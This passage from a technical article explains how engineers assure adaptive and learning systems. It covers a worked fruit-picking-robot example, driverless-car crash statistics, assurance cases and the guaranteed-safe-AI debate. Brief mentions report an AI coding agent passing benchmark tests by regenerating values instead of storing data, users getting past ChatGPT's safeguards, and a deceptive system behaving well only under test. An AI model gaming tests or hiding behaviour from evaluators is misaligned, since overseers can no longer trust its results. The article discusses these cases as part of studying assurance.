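The grower can instead test the robot and its manager as one system. The result then covers whatever mixture the manager produces, but only while the manager keeps making similar choices in similar conditions. If the mixture changes, the trials may still support a higher limit. The overall failure probability is the sum, over all combinations of configuration and conditions, of each combination's share of the trials times its failure probability. If no share grows by more than a factor *c*, and the separate failure probabilities stay the same, the overall probability also grows by at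 most a factor *c*. For example, if the manager starts using the fast setting for half the picks instead of a tenth, *c* is 5 and the limit rises from 0.001 to 0.005. A configuration that never occurred in the trials has no finite *c*, so the trials provide no limit for it.

The mixture of picks can change even when the orchard stays the same. With one fruit in ten hidden behind a branch, 25% of picks are at hidden fruit when *r* = 0.8. If the manager switches to constant retrying, the share rises to 42%, because the picks at hidden fruit are the ones that fail and get repeated. The arm is presumably also most likely to hit a branch at hidden fruit, so the collision limit rises from 0.001 to about 0.0017 even if the arm moves as before.

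Evidence collected before a change still applies in full only if the engineers can show that the change affects neither the component nor the conditions it works in. A retrained network does not meet this requirement, because retraining changes the component itself. A new model of gripper does not meet it either, unless someone can show that it moves through the branches in the same way as the old one.

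### Driverless cars: the mileage problem

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation concluded that developers could not establish the safety of driverless cars by test driving alone before putting them on the road. Human drivers in the United States then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a rate no higher than that takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

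At 25 miles per hour, the human rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so testing a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 270 times as many hours as testing this one.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but there was a death during those miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a local news report, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, fell into the road and died when another car hit him. Even if that was the only fatal crash, counting it gives a 95% upper limit of 1.75 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to judge fatal crashes separately.

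### Comparing crash rates

There is much more data on less severe crashes. Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by the company's researchers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles.

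The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in the preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Driverless car companies had to report even the slightest contact, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. To account for this difference, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

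| Produced by | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction against human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Any injury | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Any crash worth reporting to police | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Non-fatal injury | 81% (68% to 89%) |

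The intervals for Waymo are calculated from its crash counts and treat the human rates as exact. Waymo had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and about 183 injury crashes where they would have had about 1,024.

A third comparison, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, uses insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

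The agreement between these methods is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the places studied. The size of the reduction is less certain because it depends on the benchmark. In San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it is weighted toward the busier streets where its cars drive, and partly because it includes the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Waymo's intervals don't include the uncertainty in that estimate. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the overall reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

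Empty cars also account for some of the reduction in injuries. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted for Waymo, 48% of its cars had nobody inside. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opens, which don't depend on having passengers, have also fallen, by 82%.

These findings apply only to Waymo. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate crash rates for any other company because no other company publishes enough mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files crash reports, but it can compare only the types of crash, not their rates.

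### What the mileage leaves open

In the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo had no fatal crashes. Human drivers in the same areas would have had about 1.1, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about a third of the time. The zero-failure limit for those miles is 0.06 fatal crashes per million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

Splitting the data by city causes the same difficulty. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. This interval is too wide to show whether the cars were safer than human drivers in Austin, and the pooled reduction of 68% doesn't show it either.

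Waymo also pools all its software and hardware versions, because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. Because the software keeps changing, the total describes the programme's history better than the version now on the road. A new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate of such crashes is below the human one. A company that drives millions of miles a week can collect those in weeks. Showing the same for fatal crashes would take about 136 million miles without one, based on the human rate from the IIHS data. In both cases, the public shares the road with the new version while the company collects the evidence.

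Miles driven on surface streets also aren't evidence about freeways, which all of Waymo's benchmarks exclude. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service to fix how its cars handle construction sites. According to a news report on the pause, federal data showed no crashes at such sites in Phoenix, so a crash count for that city would not have revealed the problem.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

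Engineers usually know something about a new version already, because they have reviewed it and have a record of earlier versions. Bayesian estimation can use that knowledge, but the prior is hard to justify when failures are rare. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one or two statements from the assessor, and uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the robot meets its design target of at most one collision in 10,000 picks. The grower needs only one in 1,000. After *n* picks without a collision, the worst prior puts

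- probability θ exactly at 0.0001, the highest value that still meets the target;
- probability 1 − θ just above 0.001, the unacceptable value most likely to produce a clean record.

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the robot is acceptable is then at least

**θ·0.9999ⁿ / (θ·0.9999ⁿ + (1 − θ)·0.999ⁿ)**

With θ = 0.9, this reaches 95% after 830 picks. With θ = 0.5, it takes 3,270 picks, more than the 2,995 that the zero-failure test requires. That test doesn't use the assessor's opinion, and its 95% is a confidence level rather than a degree of belief, so the two results don't mean quite the same thing.

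With this method, the assessor can make limited use of evidence from an earlier configuration by using the old trials to justify a value of θ, rather than adding them to the new trials as if nothing had changed. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* similarly draws on the operating experience of previous, similar systems. But the method does not protect against an assessor's overconfidence about the similarity, because the "worst" prior is the worst only among those consistent with the assessor's beliefs.

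### Components that may have no faults

A proof that a component meets its specification makes it more likely that the component has no faults. Testing limits how often it can fail if it does have one. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, combine the two kinds of evidence. Only a faulty component can fail, so

**P(failure) = P(faulty) × P(failure, if faulty)**

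If the component has a 0.05 probability of being faulty, and a faulty component fails with probability at most 0.001 per use, its probability of failure per use is at most 0.00005. Supporting that figure at 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 60,000 failure-free trials.

The 0.00005 is an average over two possibilities, so it is not a frequency that anyone would observe. The expected number of failures in 100,000 uses is five, but a fault-free component never fails and a faulty one fails up to about 100 times.

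Littlewood and Rushby mainly study a system with two channels, which fails only if both fail. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, while channel B is simple enough that it may have none. For the fruit-picking robot, A could be the neural network, which leaves a hazard of 0.0006 per pick, and B a short, verified program that stops the arm. If the probability that B has a fault is 0.05, the hazard is at most 0.0006 × 0.05 = 0.00003 per pick.

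The grower can multiply the network's failure probability by the probability that B contains a fault, because whether B contains a fault is settled before anyone walks up to the robot and doesn't depend on which people the network misses. The grower still can't multiply the two failure probabilities, just as with the camera and the proximity sensor. This method helps only if B as a whole could be perfect. A proximity sensor that sometimes fails in dust is certain to be imperfect, so the second factor is 1 and the hazard stays at 0.0006.

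### Where the 0.05 comes from

In *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, Rushby calls the probability of perfection subjective. He also offers a frequency interpretation, in which it is the share of programs that would never fail among all those that comparable engineers might have developed. Nobody has such a collection. Even if someone did, showing at 95% confidence that at most 5% of it is faulty would take 59 comparable programs, all fault-free, which engineers can't confirm by observing that none has failed yet.

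A record without failures can reduce the doubt. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, model how the probability of perfection changes as such evidence accumulates. Suppose any fault would cause a failure at least once in 10,000 picks on average. Then 10,000 picks without a failure reduce a doubt of 0.05 to 0.019. Without such a minimum, under the worst prior, any fault would cause failures so rarely that it would almost never show up, and the doubt stays at 0.05 however long the robot works.

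The two factors may also share a weakness. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels will not be independent. Littlewood and Povyakalo look for bounds that remain valid despite this kind of uncertainty in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*. For the single component, suppose 0.01 of the 0.05 is doubt about whether the engineers described the hazard correctly. If they didn't, the proof was about the wrong property and the tests looked for the wrong failures, so the limit of 0.001 no longer applies. In the worst case, the probability of failure is 0.04 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.01, which is 200 times the original bound.

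## Building the assurance case and keeping it current

The grower now has a proof about the chain, counts from thousands of trials, test results for the camera and the proximity sensor, and some unchecked assumptions. No single item shows that the robot is fit to work in the orchard. An assurance case is a structured argument that combines such evidence to show that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers already write assurance cases for nuclear plants, medical devices and air traffic control.

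### Goals, strategies and solutions

Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram. In the widely used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), its main elements are:

- a **goal**, which is a claim about the system;
- a **strategy**, which explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals;
- a **solution**, which is a piece of evidence, such as a proof or a test report;
- a **context**, which fixes what a claim means, for example which orchard it is about;
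- an **assumption**, which the argument takes as true.

Solid-headed arrows lead from each goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows link it to its context and assumptions. A diamond under a goal means the goal still needs an argument. A triangle marks a placeholder that someone has yet to fill in.

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example for a heating system's software. The top goal is that the software is safe. The strategy splits this into one goal for the control function, supported by simulation, and one for the monitoring function, supported by testing. A third goal, supported by a formal proof, is that the two functions are independent. This goal is needed because functions that are safe separately could still interfere with each other.

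### A case for the robot

Suppose the top goal is that the robot is fit to pick fruit in this orchard this season. The context defines "fit" by two requirements: the robot gets each fruit with probability at least 0.90, and it reaches towards an undetected person on at most one pick in 10,000. The strategy is to argue separately that a robot which always retries meets each requirement.

| Requirement | Claim | Evidence | Basis |
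|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | The success probability is at least 0.923 for every *a* and *f* in their ranges | Bounds with a certificate | Proof about the chain |
| Picking | *a* and *f* are in those ranges | 10,000 trials of each kind | Statistical, 95% |
| Picking | The manager orders a retry after every failed pick | Model checking | Proof about the manager's model |
| Picking | A failed pick doesn't change the chance that the next one fails | None | Assumption |
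| Safety | The camera misses at most 4% of people | 30 misses in 1,000 images | Statistical, 95% |
| Safety | The sensor misses at most 9.5% of the people the camera misses | 30 detected out of 30 | Statistical, 95% |
| Safety | A person is within reach on at most 2% of picks | The grower's estimate | Assumption |

The safety claims together give a hazard of at most 0.02 × 0.04 × 0.095, or 0.000076 per pick, which is below the limit of 0.0001.

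### ENTRUST: a case that the system completes

This case describes one configuration. If the manager changes the configuration, part of the argument has to change too. ENTRUST, the method that Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues developed, automates this change in seven stages:

1. Engineers build the controller's models by filling in templates for the four activities of the adaptation loop. They also build Markov models of the managed system, with the values that only operation can reveal left blank.
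2. The model checker UPPAAL verifies the finished controller models. Nine generic properties apply to every system, for example that the controller never gets stuck and that it eventually carries out every plan it makes.
3. Engineers enter these results in a ready-made GSN argument. Claims that depend on conditions during operation keep their placeholders.
4. Engineers assemble the controller. It runs the verified models directly, so nobody has to translate them into code.
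5. They deploy the system, preferably in a fail-safe configuration, because the argument is still incomplete.
6. The controller measures the missing values, has PRISM check the possible configurations, and switches to the cheapest one that meets the requirements.
7. The controller puts PRISM's results into the placeholders and stores this version of the case for operators and auditors.

The templates save work but do not come with a proof. For each application, engineers add parts that are much larger than the templates, so they have to verify every finished controller.

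### An underwater vehicle and a trading service

The first experiment used a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements per 10 metres, use at most 120 joules over that distance, and minimise a weighted combination of energy use and slowness. If the controller found no suitable configuration within 2 seconds of a change, the vehicle had to stop.

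The vehicle started with sensors 2 and 3 on, at 2.8 metres per second. When sensor 3 slowed from four measurements per second to one, the original settings would have given only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller compared 147 combinations of sensors and speeds and switched to sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. When sensors 2 and 3 both degraded, the original settings would have given 7 accurate measurements per 10 metres, so the controller used sensor 1 alone and slowed the vehicle to 2.1 metres per second. In 120 further experiments with random costs and energy use, on vehicles with three to six sensors, the controller used a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

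The second experiment used a prototype of a foreign-exchange service that chains six web services, with two providers for each. A run had to succeed with probability at least 0.9 and take at most 5 seconds, with the lowest weighted combination of price and time. If the controller found no suitable combination of providers within 2 seconds, the system had to stop placing orders. When the reliability of one market-data provider fell from 0.976 to 0.9, the controller replaced it with one that was more reliable but twice as expensive. The replacement left some reliability to spare, so the controller also switched to a faster but slightly less reliable provider of economic analysis.

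UPPAAL took less than 12 minutes to check each generic property. During operation, PRISM checked all 147 vehicle configurations in under 1.5 seconds and all 64 trading configurations in under 2 seconds. With three providers per service, the trading system would have 729 configurations. Checking them at the same speed could take about 22 seconds, so the system would stop trading after almost every change.

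| Basis | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Proved about the controller models | The nine generic properties; if the analysis takes too long, the controller eventually plans the fail-safe configuration |
| Computed from the Markov models | The vehicle's measurements, energy use and cost; the trading service's reliability, response time and cost |
| Tested | The software that runs the controller models |
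| Assumed | The requirements are right; the managed system works and carries out commands in time |

Two of these results are weaker than the requirements they support. The formula that UPPAAL proved for the vehicle sets no deadline on "eventually", so the proof does not limit how long the vehicle takes to stop. The 20 measurements per 10 metres are an expected number, so a given stretch can have fewer. If accurate measurements came at random times and averaged exactly 20 per 10 metres, about 47% of those stretches would have fewer than 20.

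Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the generated cases are valid, but acknowledge that only their own groups evaluated the method and that nobody has tried it in real operation.

### Perpetual assurance

ENTRUST is one way to provide new evidence throughout a system's life, which Weyns and colleagues call perpetual assurance. Their ten requirements for it include updating the argument before the system does anything the previous version did not cover. They also require evidence for the tools, so a model checker that runs during operation has to be certified for that use. The updated argument must also be readable, because people rely on it to decide whether to use the system and to investigate failures.

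The robot can renew some of the evidence in its assurance case without human help. It can recalculate the ranges for *a* and *f* from its log, compute a new bound, and compare first and second picks to test whether failures are independent. People have to label the camera's images, test the sensor on people the camera missed, and check how often anyone is within reach. They also have to decide what to do if the log contradicts the model, because the robot can update the numbers in its chain but can't add a state for hidden fruit.

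### Arguments written to confirm a conclusion

Everything in the robot's table supports the top goal, because the table's author was looking for support. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) treats this confirmation bias as a natural concern with any assurance case. Outside reviewers help, but they usually see the case only occasionally and late in development.

Part of Bloomfield and Rushby's answer is to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. For evidence *e* and claim *c*, one measure of its weight is

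**(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))**

For example, the assumption might be that a failed pick doesn't affect the next one, and the alternative that one fruit in ten is hidden. A log in which 15% of first picks fail is equally likely under both, so it has zero weight as evidence, however long it is. If fewer than 30 of 100 second picks fail, the weight is close to 1, because that result is almost certain if the assumption is true and practically impossible if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend comparing these likelihoods informally, without calculating the weight.

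Their example is a claim that a system "passed N tests". Even a very unreliable system will eventually pass any number of tests if failures along the way don't count, so the claim has to be that the system passed N tests in succession, with no other failures.

### Defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a method proposed by Bloomfield and Rushby, also requires engineers to search for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and record them in the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

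Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, describe assurance cases in which anyone can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any part. Until someone resolves the doubt, the software treats that part as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top goal. If the doubt is justified, the engineers have to change the argument or the system, or explicitly accept the flaw as a small enough residual risk. If it is mistaken, it stays in the case as a comment for later reviewers who may have the same doubt.

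The robot's case has an undercutting defeater. Its strategy treats picking and safety separately, but it has no goal like the heating system's third, which states that the two parts are independent. Picking and safety interfere because the camera's false alarms make the robot abandon fruit, which cuts its success probability to 0.867. The picking requirement therefore fails, even though every claim in the table could be true.

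The designers could have the robot wait until the alarm clears and then continue, so that it loses time instead of fruit to false alarms. This introduces a new defeater to the safety argument. If the robot looks at the same person three times, the hazard bound triples to 0.00023, more than twice the limit of 0.0001. To bring the bound back below the limit, the sensor would have to detect 71 people the camera missed, instead of 30, without a failure.

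A team can record only the defeaters that someone has found, and Bloomfield and colleagues leave the systematic search for them to separate work. In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby suggested having a different team argue that the top claim is false. The software counts a designated assumption as true and an accepted residual risk as a refuted objection. A team in a hurry could therefore complete its case by labelling gaps as assumptions or accepted risks, and only a reviewer who reads the justifications would notice.

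Some defeaters appear only after deployment. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends investigating these as quickly as possible, starting with the most significant. For an adaptive system, engineers also have to decide in advance what the system does until a defeater is resolved. The robot could use its fallback, at least when the defeater challenges a safety claim.

### Multiplying confidence

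Calculating confidence in the top goal from the confidence in each claim becomes less useful as the number of claims grows. The robot's case has three statistical claims at 95%. If they are independent and everything else is certain, multiplying them gives a confidence of about 86%. Adding the doubts, which works without independence, gives at least 85%. For a case with 20 claims at 95%, multiplying gives 36%, while the doubts add up to 100%, so the lower bound is zero.

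A bigger problem is that an author can raise the product by leaving out assumptions. If the grower gives the assumption about failed picks a confidence of 80%, the product falls to 69%. Deleting the assumption from the case brings the product back to 86%, although the robot hasn't changed. The product also mixes confidence levels with an opinion, the grower's 80%.

More elaborate methods have not solved this. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposals for quantifying confidence in assurance cases and, by altering the proposals' own examples, showed that every one could give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers should establish that the subclaims imply the claim above them before considering confidence. If an author deletes a necessary assumption, the subclaims no longer imply that claim. When the reasoning is sound, they accept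 multiplying confidence values for independent claims. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives, beginning with whether the argument is logically sound.

### New numbers and old assumptions

An automatic update can make a case look current when it isn't. ENTRUST replaces PRISM's results after every adaptation, but the evidence that the vehicle carries out its commands and that its Markov model has the right structure still dates from before deployment. Similarly, the robot could recompute its bound every night while the assumption about failed picks stays unchanged from spring.

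*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* proposes attaching monitors to the assumptions. If a monitor detects a violation, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, the claim reopens. Engineers then sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and importance for safety. A monitor could compare the robot's first and second picks, but no monitor on the robot could count the people that both the camera and the sensor missed.

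The monitors are still future work. The part that exists is a program that reruns PRISM whenever someone saves the file of properties, then rebuilds the GSN argument from the results. Its example, a robot that inspects nuclear stores, shows what such an update can overlook. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers emergency mode. The formula is

`P>=1 [ F (rad=2 & sw=2) ]`

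which requires only that critical radiation and emergency mode occur together at some point. A robot that ignored the first critical reading and reacted to the second would satisfy it. A separate check of the robot's speed commands partly covers this gap, but rerunning PRISM would only confirm the weaker property again. To notice the difference, a person has to compare the formula with its description.

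### Cases for components that learn

Research on keeping assurance cases up to date for systems with learned components is at an early stage. ScenicProver can generate an assurance case from its contracts, but its case studies contain no neural network. The nuclear robot's framework leaves learned components to future work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls for continuous assurance cases, in which evidence from operation can strengthen, challenge or invalidate a claim. It notes that principled rules for doing this have yet to be developed.

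*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) explains that traditional assurance cases fit autonomous systems poorly because they assume that the system and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage the changes. An autonomous system can change too fast for people to maintain its case by hand, and it may produce some of the evidence itself. The paper therefore recommends that the case also record who or what generated each piece of evidence, which assumptions have changed, and which events have invalidated a claim.

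If the fruit-picking robot retrains its detector overnight, the claims about the camera and the sensor both lose their support, because the new detector may miss different people. Nobody can renew both claims by morning, but the robot can keep using the old detector until the case for the new one is complete.

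## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Someone who did not write the robot's assurance case, perhaps an inspector or an insurer, eventually has to accept or reject the guarantee. According to an old objection, the proofs in the case can't guarantee anything about a physical robot.

### Fetzer's objection and the replies

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that the idea of verifying programs rests on a double meaning. An algorithm can be verified by proof because it is a logical structure, but a program is a causal model of that structure, and its behavior also depends on the machine that runs it. He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable method of verifying programs is "not even a theoretical possibility".

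Fetzer's claim that program verification is impossible drew angry replies. One letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field, saying it had never aimed to provide an absolute guarantee. Ladkin (2019), in a mailing-list post titled *Fetzer*, refutes the claim in a few lines. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is true of everything, the proof takes one step. This shows that verification is possible, but proving that a robot's software meets a specification that requires nothing gives a reviewer no reason to trust the robot.

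Fault counts are a better reply. The developers of seL4, the core of an operating system, proved its 8,700 lines of C code correct. *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that they found 16 bugs by testing and 144 more during verification. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its developers proved most of it correct. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022), its releases have had far fewer bugs than ordinary compilers, and none of their known bugs were in the verified parts. Most were in the unproved last stage, which prints the instructions. The proof removed whole classes of fault, and engineers could see from the list of unproved parts where to test.

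A proof can still succeed for the wrong reason. *MutDafny* (2025) cites a study by Fonseca and colleagues that found 16 faults in three formally verified distributed systems, some caused by incorrect or incomplete specifications. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) describes checks that no run of the program could reach, so the proof succeeded without checking anything. Similarly, the robot's property "whenever the camera reports a person, the arm stops" is true in any model where the camera never reports a person.

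A reviewer can look for such faults by breaking the system on purpose. *MutDafny* automates this for programs in the language Dafny. It makes a small change to a program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification may be too weak. For the robot, setting *r* to 0 cuts the success probability to 0.8075, so a check of the 0.90 requirement should fail. If it passes, the tool is not checking that requirement against the changed model.

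### Three gaps

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, sort the ways an approved program can fail into three gaps:

- The **evaluation gap** is the chance that the program violates its written requirements within the model, although the evaluator accepted it.
- The **requirement gap** is the difference between the written requirements and what people want.
- The **model gap** is the difference between the model and the world.

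A sound proof closes only the evaluation gap. In one example, an AI coding agent asked to speed up a database made it six times faster and passed every correctness test by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values instead of storing them. Nobody had written down that a database must store what its users give it, and the test data didn't resemble real data.

The robot has all three gaps. Value iteration that stops too early leaves an evaluation gap. A run in which the robot bruises the fruit still counts as a success under the formula, which is a requirement gap. The hidden fruit is a model gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify the requirement and model gaps as closed in an open, changing world. A reviewer who insists on such certification would have to reject every system, so the practical question is how well the evidence limits the size of these gaps.

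### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proof to play a much larger part in approving AI systems. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), they propose that safety-critical AI should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
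- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a **verifier**, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The robot already has small versions of all three: the Markov chain, the PCTL formula and PRISM.

Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

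"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models run from level 0 (none) to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and no model is needed. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees.

The robot's certificate is short enough to check by hand, so its verifier reaches level 10. Its chain is at best a level 3 world model, which means human experts have fully audited it, and the answer would still be wrong if they missed the hidden fruit. The verifier's level is the easiest to raise and the most impressive to quote, so a reviewer should ask for each level separately.

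Dalrymple and colleagues suggest discounting a proof for possible errors in the model. Suppose a proof shows that the arm never hits anyone in 200 picks, and the model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 per pick. The reviewer should then give the result a probability of at least 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. But someone has to justify the 0.001, which by the zero-failure bound takes 2,995 picks on which the model was right and a way to tell whether it was.

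### Can anyone validate the world model?

Dickson (2024) applies Fetzer's objection to AI in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers formally verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

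He also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body's 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because the developer then has to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would rather developers spent that time asking directly what could go wrong.

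*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, answers both critics. Its main reply is that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. The model must include everything that can happen, but it may also include much that never will. For example, showing that none of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell would be enough to guarantee that the virus can't infect people, without simulating the disease. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

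The robot's braking calculation works the same way. It is based only on the assumption that nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, so there is no need to predict where a person will walk. A reviewer can check that limit by timing people in the orchard. The method is convincing when the limit is simple and measurable.

It works much less well for the hidden fruit. A sound model could let the pick-failure probability take any value from 1/15, the rate for exposed fruit, to 0.90, the rate for hidden fruit. With constant retrying, that model's worst-case success probability is 0.655, while the true figure is 0.917. The guarantee is correct but too weak to show that the system meets a requirement of 0.90. To get a useful one, the engineers have to model the hidden fruit explicitly, which requires knowing that it exists.

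The proponents also reply that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps a reviewer, who can challenge a written assumption, but writing an assumption down doesn't test it. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, also warns that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish a world model's safety. The robot's chain, for example, predicts the failure rate of first picks perfectly and is still misleading.

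The reply also describes the proposed approach as unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, and better suited to electrical grids and supply chains.

The proponents expect AI to help people write the models. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI does this on its own. Five language models turned descriptions of nine simple games into 135 formal models. Of these, 134 passed mechanical checks, such as whether the probabilities add up to 1, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly.

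That comparison is somewhat harsh, because a correct model that splits one state into two doesn't match. This may be partly why Claude Opus 5, a recent language model from Anthropic, produced a match in only one of 27 attempts, while the much older Llama 3.3 70B did in nine. Even so, a reviewer should give no credit for passing the mechanical checks alone, since nearly every model did.

### What the British programme changed

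Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, to put the proposal into practice. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original aim was to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees.

In November 2025, Dalrymple stopped a competition to fund a team that would develop machine learning for the programme. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for this work went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

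The programme then cancelled a second funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Projects from the first call continue. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the supply chains' processes. The programme's revised plan from May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, still presents guarantees for physical systems as a goal.

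ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress, not to trouble with world models. But the programme has moved towards software, where even the critics accept that proof is useful. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

### What the rules accept

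Regulators and standards bodies have acted while this debate continues. Five documents are especially relevant to systems that adapt or learn. UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a medical device before making them. The EU AI Act is a law that covers many industries.

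| Document | Status and date | Main evidence | Changes after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard; first edition 2020, third edition 2023 | Argument: a safety case, with no fixed pass mark | Developers monitor the case's claims in the field and update it |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Specification, a step below a full standard; December 2024 | Argument, supported by tests and evidence about the data | Assurance continues during operation |
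| EASA concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance, not binding; March 2024 | Statistics and argument, including evidence that a model generalises beyond its training data | Applies to models that stop learning before approval |
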